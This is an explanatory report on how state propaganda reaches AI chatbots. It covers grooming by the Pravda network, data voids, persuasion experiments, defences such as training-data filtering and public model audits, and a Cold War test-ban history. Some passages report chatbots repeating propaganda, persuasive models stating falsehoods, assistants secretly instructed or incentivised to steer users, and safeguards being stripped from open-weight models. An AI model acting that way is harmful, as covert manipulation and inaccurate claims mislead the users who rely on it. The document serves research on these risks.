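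Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked the chatbots about 15 false claims that had appeared on the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48%, and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

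The test shows that chatbots repeated the claims, but not that they got them from the network. Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least about 94 of these had no such link. Because the network copies its articles from elsewhere, the chatbots could have found the same claims at their source.

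In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full list. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions several times each to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four, about 1%, used a Pravda site to back a false claim.

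Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that answers draw on poor sources. None of their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced a Pravda citation. All 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon was supervising 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. No serious newspaper had covered such claims, so a search found little except the sites that had made them.

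Data voids explain the citations well, but they don't rule out grooming. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim and never cited a Pravda site. It may have invented those answers or learned the claims in training, which would leave no link to find. Data voids also don't explain why somebody published a page, only why a chatbot picks it up. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates almost everything. But at nearly 10,000 articles a day, Pravda could fill many voids without targeting them. An article in Lawfare also treats data voids and deliberate seeding as problems that can occur together.

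Measurements from 2026 vary even more:

- In July the British think tank Demos published a study of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
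- In October the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that it had chosen because they were data voids. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).
- In December Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, reported on a larger, automated audit. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When they did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

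These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Suppose that one question in 100 about the war falls into a data void, and that chatbots repeat false claims in 70% of those answers but in only 1% of the others. The overall rate would then be about 1.7% (0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 1), so one study could correctly report 70% while another correctly reports that the problem is rare. How much the problem matters depends on how often people ask about obscure claims, which most of this research can't show because it uses invented questions. Questions that fall into data voids may become common in the first hours after an attack, for example, when reliable reports don't exist yet.

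### Influence without listeners

A chatbot repeats a phrase from a government script in the same tone as the rest of its answer, so readers can't allow for the source as Soviet listeners could allow for a station's reputation. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. The source is often lost before training starts, since most of the Chinese pages that matched such scripts were not on government or news sites.

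When a chatbot retrieves material, it can show its sources, but a link helps only readers who know what it leads to. Alyukov's team found 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim. Only one of them explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side in a set of conflicting reports. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes chatbots that used Pravda content without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though they also cited reports that documented those links.

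Radio propagandists also sometimes hid their identity, as East Germany's clandestine stations did, but they still had to persuade people to tune in. A web page can influence a chatbot even if no person reads it, as long as a program collects it for training or finds it in a search. The government behind the page doesn't have to intend this. Waight's team has no evidence that any government has tried to influence models through its media, though they expect governments to try now that the effect is known.

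A broadcaster failed if it had no listeners, and surveys such as Radio Liberty's could detect this. Surveys of chatbot users can't measure the reach of Chinese scripts or Pravda articles in the same way, because users don't know they have read them.

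## Experiments on whether conversations with AI change beliefs

A false answer about Bucha does more harm if the person who asked believes it. Audits can't show whether people believe the answers, because they examine only the answers. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this by asking people what they think before and after a conversation with an AI model.

### Measuring a change of mind

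In the standard design, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange text messages with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers assign other people at random to a control group, which discusses something unrelated or has no conversation. They need this group because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If both groups start at the same average and ratings rise by 10 points after the persuasive conversation and by 2 points in the control group, the effect is 8 points.

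This line of research began to grow quickly in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a chatbot to argue people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026), which combines the early trials with a new one, reports that belief fell by about 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it.

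In a smaller experiment, reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults each debated a model for three rounds. The model argued against the participant's view of one of two claims: that national security requires some government surveillance, or that social media makes people stupid. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the model's side, the average rating rose from 25.4 to 35.8, still on the participants' original side of the midpoint. Participants could choose only multiples of 20, so the average would rise by about this much if roughly half of them moved one step towards the model and the rest stayed put (10.4 ÷ 20 = 0.52). The study had no control group without a persuasive conversation, so part of the rise may be chance. Someone who started at 0, for instance, could only stay there or move up.

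### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain. Its three experiments recorded 76,977 participants, though some people may be counted more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, even though participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

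The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points out of 100, and by about 15 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers also measured how much different changes to a model added:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
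| A second AI picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

A second AI had learned from earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most. With its help, a small open-weight model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A government or political group with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive model. Tailoring replies to each participant, which had worried many people, had the smallest effect.

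The most effective changes worked mostly by getting the model to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, and one reason may be that people can't produce claims as quickly. But the more claims a model made, the less reliable they tended to be. An AI model that Hackenburg and colleagues had compared with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when they told it to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions.

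In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, it made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. This works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims in a conversation designed for maximum persuasion (22.1 × 0.297) and about 0.9 in an average one.

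The false claims seem to be a side effect of the demand for more facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model that has to produce a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. A government that wants a persuasive model doesn't have to train it to lie, but the model may become less accurate anyway.

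### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Chatbots talked with 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, arguing for one of two leading candidates. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

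The chatbot that supported Trump had less effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron puts the shift at 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the study's authors, put it at 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

Facts again mattered most. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts.

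Most participants did not change how they planned to vote, but about one in 25 did in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. People who ask a national chatbot about the news usually get no such warning.

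### How long the effects last

Much of the change usually fades within weeks. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had a shorter follow-up, short conversations made people's moral judgements harsher or more lenient, and these changes grew over two weeks instead of fading. Moral judgements may be more stable than political opinions once they have changed, but two weeks is too short to tell.

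An effect that fades could still matter if people heard the same account every week, as they might from a national AI system. Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, so they can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Foreign labels and hidden slants

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst tested whether people resist a rival country's AI. Some participants read that their opponent was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. People with the "Chinese" model trusted its intentions less beforehand, but they changed their minds about as much as the others.

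The result rules out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) The label might have mattered more if the model had been defending China's position on Taiwan instead of discussing social media.

A direct warning about bias does make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Telling them beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. ChatGPT's position matched what most economists think, so the warning made people less likely to give up their misconceptions. A government that tells its citizens that foreign AI is hostile could likewise make them less willing to accept accurate answers.

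Other researchers have tested models that don't announce their aims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found measurable changes in belief when models with a hidden incentive gave people everyday advice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), some models steered participants without explicit instructions to manipulate them. On public policy, 46% of participants reversed their belief after talking to such a model, compared with 31% in a baseline without AI. On health, the AI did worse than the baseline (41% compared with 46%), so a result for one subject is a poor guide to another.

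### Answers that leave facts out

Rival national systems often differ in what they omit, and Waldron quotes Rand's warning that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". But no published experiment seems to have measured what people believe after reading answers from a censored model, or answers that omit a key fact without arguing for a position.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides some evidence on how readers respond when an answer includes a fact but buries it. When questions contained a factual error, models' answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained the correction. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 29% of the time after reading an indirect correction, compared with 47% after an explicit one. The figures for German speakers were similar, but among Chinese speakers explicit corrections did not reliably change beliefs.

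People also misread which position a model's answer supports. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, and were much more likely to do so if they had misunderstood that position. If readers often miss what an answer contains, removing a fact may change their beliefs less than audits of the text would suggest. But *Pushback in a Haystack* used technical questions, and readers would probably notice a sentence about a massacre more easily than a correction about chemistry.

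Researchers could test the effects of omission directly by adapting the method of *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), which gave participants fact-checking chatbots that could search only left-leaning or only right-leaning news sites. Limiting one chatbot to Russian state sites and the other to independent sites would come closer to comparing national systems.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

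Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted chatbot under conditions close to ordinary use. They built an assistant using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting accustomed to the assistant and then used it for eight more. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

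One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an assistant without these instructions, and one of the two also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation. The hidden arguments shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

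One reason was that the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject come up more often, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, however. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.07 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.51), or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

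The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time.

Users of the slanted assistant rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company in a protected national market could worry less about this than one with competitors.

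### From paid participants to a whole country

Most persuasion experiments pay people to focus on one subject, but ordinary users can avoid it. In *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, Shen (2025) reports six survey experiments in which propaganda affected people differently when they had to read it than when they chose to.

Few people seem to choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% were about elections or voting. At those rates, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 political ones a year, and fewer than three about elections. The numbers vary greatly between people, and those who ask most about politics are likely to have the firmest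 views.

Users also choose their system and can compare its answers with other sources. After an experiment, participants go back to newspapers and friends that may contradict the model, which may help explain why the effects fade. The effects might last longer in a country whose media all repeat the chatbot's account. But people there would have heard that account anyway, so the chatbot itself might change fewer minds.

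A dominant assistant arguably has advantages that no experiment reproduces. People consult it every day, and its answers seldom look like advocacy. A Russian who asks Alice about Bucha has raised the subject, wants an answer and may not expect an argument.

The eight-week experiment is evidence against part of this reply. Daily use of an assistant with a hidden slant had little effect when the slant could appear only if a relevant topic came up. But the experiment didn't test an assistant that gives a false account every time someone asks for the facts. It also concerned a policy, which people can judge by their own values, whereas most people can learn about a distant massacre only from others. The surveys of Soviet travellers suggested that foreign radio, too, mattered most for specific events that the state was hiding. Together, these kinds of indirect evidence suggest that a national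 AI system is more likely to change what people believe about particular events than to change their general political outlook, though an experiment could still prove this wrong.

Nearly all of this research took place in countries where people can easily find competing accounts. One exception is *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek's influence in China, but its subject was genetically modified food.

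No study appears to show that national AI systems have caused a population's factual beliefs to diverge. According to Euronews (2026), Pan and Xu, who audited Chinese models, say only that censorship "may shape" users' access to information. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* asked users in China about trust, not what they believed had happened in the world.

To show that beliefs diverge, researchers would need to ask people in two countries the same factual questions before and after one country came to rely on a national AI system. They would also have to separate the system's influence from the influence of newspapers and television, which already differ between rival states. Russia's main rules on approved models take effect in March 2027, so researchers still have time to take a first measurement there.

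## Defences against foreign influence and their costs

Nobody has yet shown that a foreign AI model changed what a whole population believes, so governments are defending against a harm of unknown size, though the costs of their defences are easier to see.

### Blocking foreign models

A government can block a foreign chatbot by filtering its website, removing its app from stores or forbidding domestic firms to use it. Soviet jamming of foreign radio reduced the time people spent listening more than it reduced the number of listeners. When China blocked Instagram, millions of users turned to VPNs because they had lost something they enjoyed. A ban on a chatbot should therefore work best where few people depend on it, or where a domestic one is about as good. People who already doubt their own government's account are the most likely to get round the ban.

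Open-weight models are harder to block, because people can run their own copies. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, illustrates the problem with a case from OpenAI. In February 2026 the company reported that it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI could ban the account because the user relied on its service, but it could not have shut down a Chinese model running on the user's own computer.

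Governments can make open-weight models hard to reach. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. Most people therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, and a government can regulate the host. It can also block the sites that distribute weights. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*. But smaller models run on a laptop, and nobody can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

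Banning a company's app does not remove any slant in the model's weights. Remler cites research that found DeepSeek-V3 still followed Chinese censorship when people used it through Microsoft's cloud service. Banning DeepSeek's app is a sensible response to the worry that personal data will go to China, but it only partly addresses the problem of slanted answers.

Blocking a foreign model also takes away accurate answers. In Samokhodskyi's test, DeepSeek described the war accurately in English and Ukrainian, so a Ukrainian who lost access to it would lose mostly correct information, along with a cheap tool for ordinary work. A democracy that blocked a model because of the opinions in its answers would also weaken the argument that the United States once made against jamming. Keeping foreign models off official devices avoids most of these problems but does not protect the public.

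### Filtering the training text

A developer can instead let the foreign text circulate but keep it out of a model's training data. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that covers 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers believe they were the first to filter state propaganda this way.

They first blacklisted websites in every language, covering sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Going beyond blacklists made sense because Waight and colleagues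 had found most of the Chinese government's wording outside known government and news sites.

Nobody knows whether Tilde's filter made the model less prone to propaganda. The developers measured grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge and translation. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in the model's Latvian, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. But the developers did not test for political bias, partly because the existing tests don't cover most of the model's languages. They also didn't train a second copy on unfiltered text for comparison, which would have been very expensive. Waight's team showed with Llama that adding government scripts to the training data can shift a model's answers, so removing them may well help. But the effect could be small, because the deleted text was 5% of the text in one of 34 languages, and the filter doesn't affect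 pages that a chatbot looks up later.

The objection that filtering replaces one state's line with another's has some force here, because government bodies drew up part of the blacklist. A program that sorts documents by vocabulary also can't reliably distinguish a denial of the Bucha massacre from an independent Russian journalist's report on it, because both use many of the same words. The filter probably deleted both. The developers concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from online forums. The model's information about the war must now come mostly from text in other languages, including Ukrainian and Polish, whose speakers also have strong views on the war.

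The developers reply that the Russian government had already filtered this text. Russians who publicly oppose the war risk up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages reflect what the law allows more than what people think. The developers also say the law required them to exclude sanctioned sites. Russian censorship is a good reason not to treat the Russian web as a fair sample of Russian opinion, but it doesn't justify deleting whole topics, since that removes dissenting views along with the official ones. A better filter would keep the exiled Russian press. Tilde has at least described its filtering rules and released the model's weights, so anyone who suspects a Latvian slant can test for one.

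### Testing foreign models in public

Governments can also allow foreign models and warn people about their flaws. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that they echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

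According to Remler, CAISI asked models 190 questions in English and Chinese about China's history, politics and foreign relations, from the Tiananmen Square massacre to the invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. A model's score was the percentage of party talking points that its answers reflected. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the scores reflect the models' weights, not the filters in DeepSeek's app. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. The table gives DeepSeek's scores, and those for V3.1 come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

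| DeepSeek model | Released | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |

V3.1 came after R1-0528 and scored less than half as much in both languages, so the scores don't support Remler's conclusion that each new Chinese model is more aligned with the party. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reflected about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the first test and warned against comparing the two sets of scores directly, though Remler lists them as one series.

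*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, gives a far higher figure than CAISI's. It found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the party, according to Taipei Times (2025). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the committee counted answers that DeepSeek had changed or withheld, including through automated filtering, while CAISI counted talking points in the answers of models without the app's filters. Neither number measures what share of DeepSeek's answers in general are false.

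CAISI's evaluation has two design weaknesses: it tested only for Chinese official narratives, and it used American models as the standard for an uncensored answer. Running the same test with disputed US government claims might show where American models are weak. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When the evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Readers in other countries therefore have a reason to discount the scores, but the scores may still be right, since academic audits also found that Chinese models censor more.

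Three later evaluations include no narrative score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards against misuse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), conducted jointly with a British institute, covered only hacking, although a second government's involvement could have made a narrative test more credible abroad.

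Small countries may have to write their own tests, because an American test built around Chinese history could easily miss evasive or ideological answers about their own affairs. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) found that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 but became more evasive and ideological on questions closer to the present. It often declined to discuss a 2023 interview in which China's ambassador to France said that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law.

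Publishing test results can influence developers, at least on some subjects. Remler reports that new versions of several Chinese models almost stopped refusing harmful questions about biology, and that refusals recovered only after public tests exposed the change. On political subjects, Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to ignore foreign criticism, so public tests are more likely to influence people choosing a model than developers. The results need to appear early to influence that choice. By the time of CAISI's first evaluation, downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish results within 72 hours of a model's release.

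### Showing sources and competing accounts

Blocking, filtering and narrative tests all require someone to decide which account is wrong. Asmolov proposes that AI systems do more to show users how accounts differ. An answer would separate verifiable claims, contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them into layers. For Bucha, the first layer might include the fact that Russian troops killed civilians there, and the second might include the arguments over who ordered the killings. An interface could also simulate a debate between recognisable viewpoints.

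Parts of Asmolov's proposal already exist. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, considers whether the people who found a note helpful usually disagree with one another. Polis, an online discussion tool, maps where a group's opinions agree and differ. Asmolov doesn't regard all claims as equally valid, and describes the proposal as exploratory and largely untested.

A balanced presentation can lend weight to a falsehood. Li and colleagues found that giving models every claimant's media did not make them more accurate about disputed territories. Asmolov reports that in Iran, fact-checkers linked to the regime cited AI-altered images of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. An accurate statement about an image can support a false conclusion about an event, so it isn't enough for each claim in the first layer to be true.

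Asmolov thinks authoritarian governments would find such a system harder to exploit because it wouldn't give a single verdict. That seems too hopeful, since somebody still has to decide which layer a claim belongs in. A Kremlin-approved model could list the Bucha killings as a contested interpretation, which would look more balanced than simply denying them.

Layered answers should help most when rival states agree on what happened but disagree about blame or values. When they dispute the event itself, a layered answer should state the established fact first and say plainly that the official denial is false, because readers often miss indirect corrections.

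### Offering the other side's public an alternative

The defences described so far protect a country's own public, but the United States has also tried for decades to give people under censorship another source of news. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency responsible for Voice of America to cut its work to the legal minimum. The agency put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave and moved to end its grants to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and to Radio Free Asia, the surrogate broadcaster for China and several of its neighbours.

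A federal judge ordered the agency to restore services that April, but an appeals court suspended much of the order, and the litigation continued into 2026. RFE/RL stayed on the air with fewer staff and emergency money from the EU. RFA stopped producing news at the end of October 2025 and resumed some broadcasts to China in February 2026.

The Soviet surveys suggest that listeners lose most when their government is hiding a particular event. The cuts may also affect AI models, which train on the stations' web pages and retrieve them when answering questions. RFA's Uyghur service was one of the few independent news sources in Uyghur, and state and public outlets supply an unusually large share of the web text in that language. With less independent reporting, a data void is more likely for questions in Uyghur about the detention camps in Xinjiang. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

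A government-funded station is itself a form of foreign influence. Its defenders usually reply that its journalists are independent, but that has been harder to argue since the media ratings of VOA and RFE/RL changed in 2025. A developer who used those ratings to filter out state propaganda would now exclude both stations along with Russia's RT.

Retrained open models offer another alternative. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The original had refused such questions or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position. Perplexity reported that the new version reasoned about as well as the original. Its weights are public, so users don't have to rely on Perplexity's service.

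Such a model still depends on one American company's idea of a full answer. It also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek released a stronger R1 three months later, so someone would have had to repeat the work. People also have to want the model, and the experiment with Beijing students suggests they often won't.

The freedom to alter a model creates a more serious risk. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if these resist ordinary prompts well. A user who can remove a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen may also be able to remove its refusal to help with a biological weapon.

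### Safeguards that also suit a censor

Perplexity removed political refusals through further training, the same method Chinese developers use to add them. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods in general, meaning those developers use to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, work no matter who chooses the values. Researchers who improve these methods therefore also improve a censor's tools. The table summarises how Ball and Hackemann compare the three main places to intervene.

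| Method | Computing power needed | Ease of change | Depth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Hidden instructions and filters in the running service | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

The methods that protect a model from foreign influence can also be misused, in authoritarian states and elsewhere. Chinese companies filter "problematic" text before training, much as Tilde did, and the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training domestic models. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

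If protection and censorship use the same techniques, something else has to distinguish them. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. By this standard, Tilde's published filter is easier to defend than a secret one, though it still has the drawback of deleting independent Russian journalism.

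Better methods would probably help censors most by making censorship more precise. Crude censorship is easy to notice, as when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. A more accurate system would block only what the government cared about, so fewer users would notice. If researchers found a way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's weapons-related safeguards, a Chinese developer could also use it to make political refusals permanent. Retrained versions without those refusals, such as Perplexity's, would then be much harder to produce.

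Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, and democracies have courts and constitutions to prevent abuse. But alignment methods give a government something a ban doesn't, which is a domestic model that people can use for work and that stays silent about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Courts may not help much against companies, since the American constitution's protection of free speech may extend to a firm that slants its own model.

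Ball and Hackemann reject the idea of stopping alignment research and treating jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) as a way to protect freedom, like VPNs. They argue that models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists, and that reports have already linked badly aligned chatbots to suicides. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training methods, developing tests that don't need the company's cooperation, and keeping many competing models available. These measures offer less to users in China, where more than a thousand registered services all follow the same content rules, than to users in countries where people can act on what an auditor finds.

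### Sovereign models for small languages

The case for many competing models also supports countries building their own. Nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing models cover only partly or poorly, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. It cites an earlier study of the languages of the Baltic states, which found that leading open-weight models such as Llama 3 made a mistake in about one word in six when they wrote freely. A Latvian whose chatbot writes bad Latvian may ask in Russian or English instead, and get answers shaped by the text in that language. A good Latvian model could therefore protect the language and people's access to accurate information.

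Governments with other aims use similar arguments. Asmolov notes that the BRICS countries, which include Russia and China, present sovereign AI in their declarations as a safeguard against cultural homogenisation.

Tilde's model gives Latvians another option without removing any. Russia's new law, by contrast, will permit rules from March 2027 that reserve a use for approved models, and such a rule would reduce people's choice. Protecting a language also doesn't require political controls on content. Tilde's developers attribute the model's fluency to how they balanced the languages during training, a separate step from deleting Russian documents about the war.

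## How the Cold War blocs came to share scientific facts about nuclear danger

Defences keep foreign influence out, but rival states sometimes need to accept the same facts, especially about dangers to both. A shared fact is a claim that people in rival states accept and know the other side accepts too. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists argued over nuclear tests, the climate after a nuclear war and the Chernobyl accident, and eventually agreed at least partly on each.

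### Telling a small explosion from an earthquake

In the late 1950s both superpowers were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States first wanted to know whether it could detect a secret test. An underground test produces seismic waves, but so does an earthquake. In principle the first movement of the ground distinguishes them, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But background noise can hide that first movement if the event is small.

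Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published by the CIA, calls the meeting in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists had seismic data from only one underground explosion, a small American test, but they agreed that a control system was technically feasible and recommended 170 to 180 monitoring posts around the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that they estimated 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like a five-kiloton explosion, and that they wanted inspectors to visit the sites.

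The agreement soon broke down. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded from the data that small explosions were much harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider it, and when scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they disagreed about almost everything. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the argument from the verbatim records.

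Each side had a formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Both formulas give a magnitude of 5.3 at about 45 kilotons. For one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the Soviet figure implies waves about 3.5 times as large (10^0.55). Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the choice of formula also changed how many earthquakes a monitoring system would have to rule out. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet scientists put it at 3,000.

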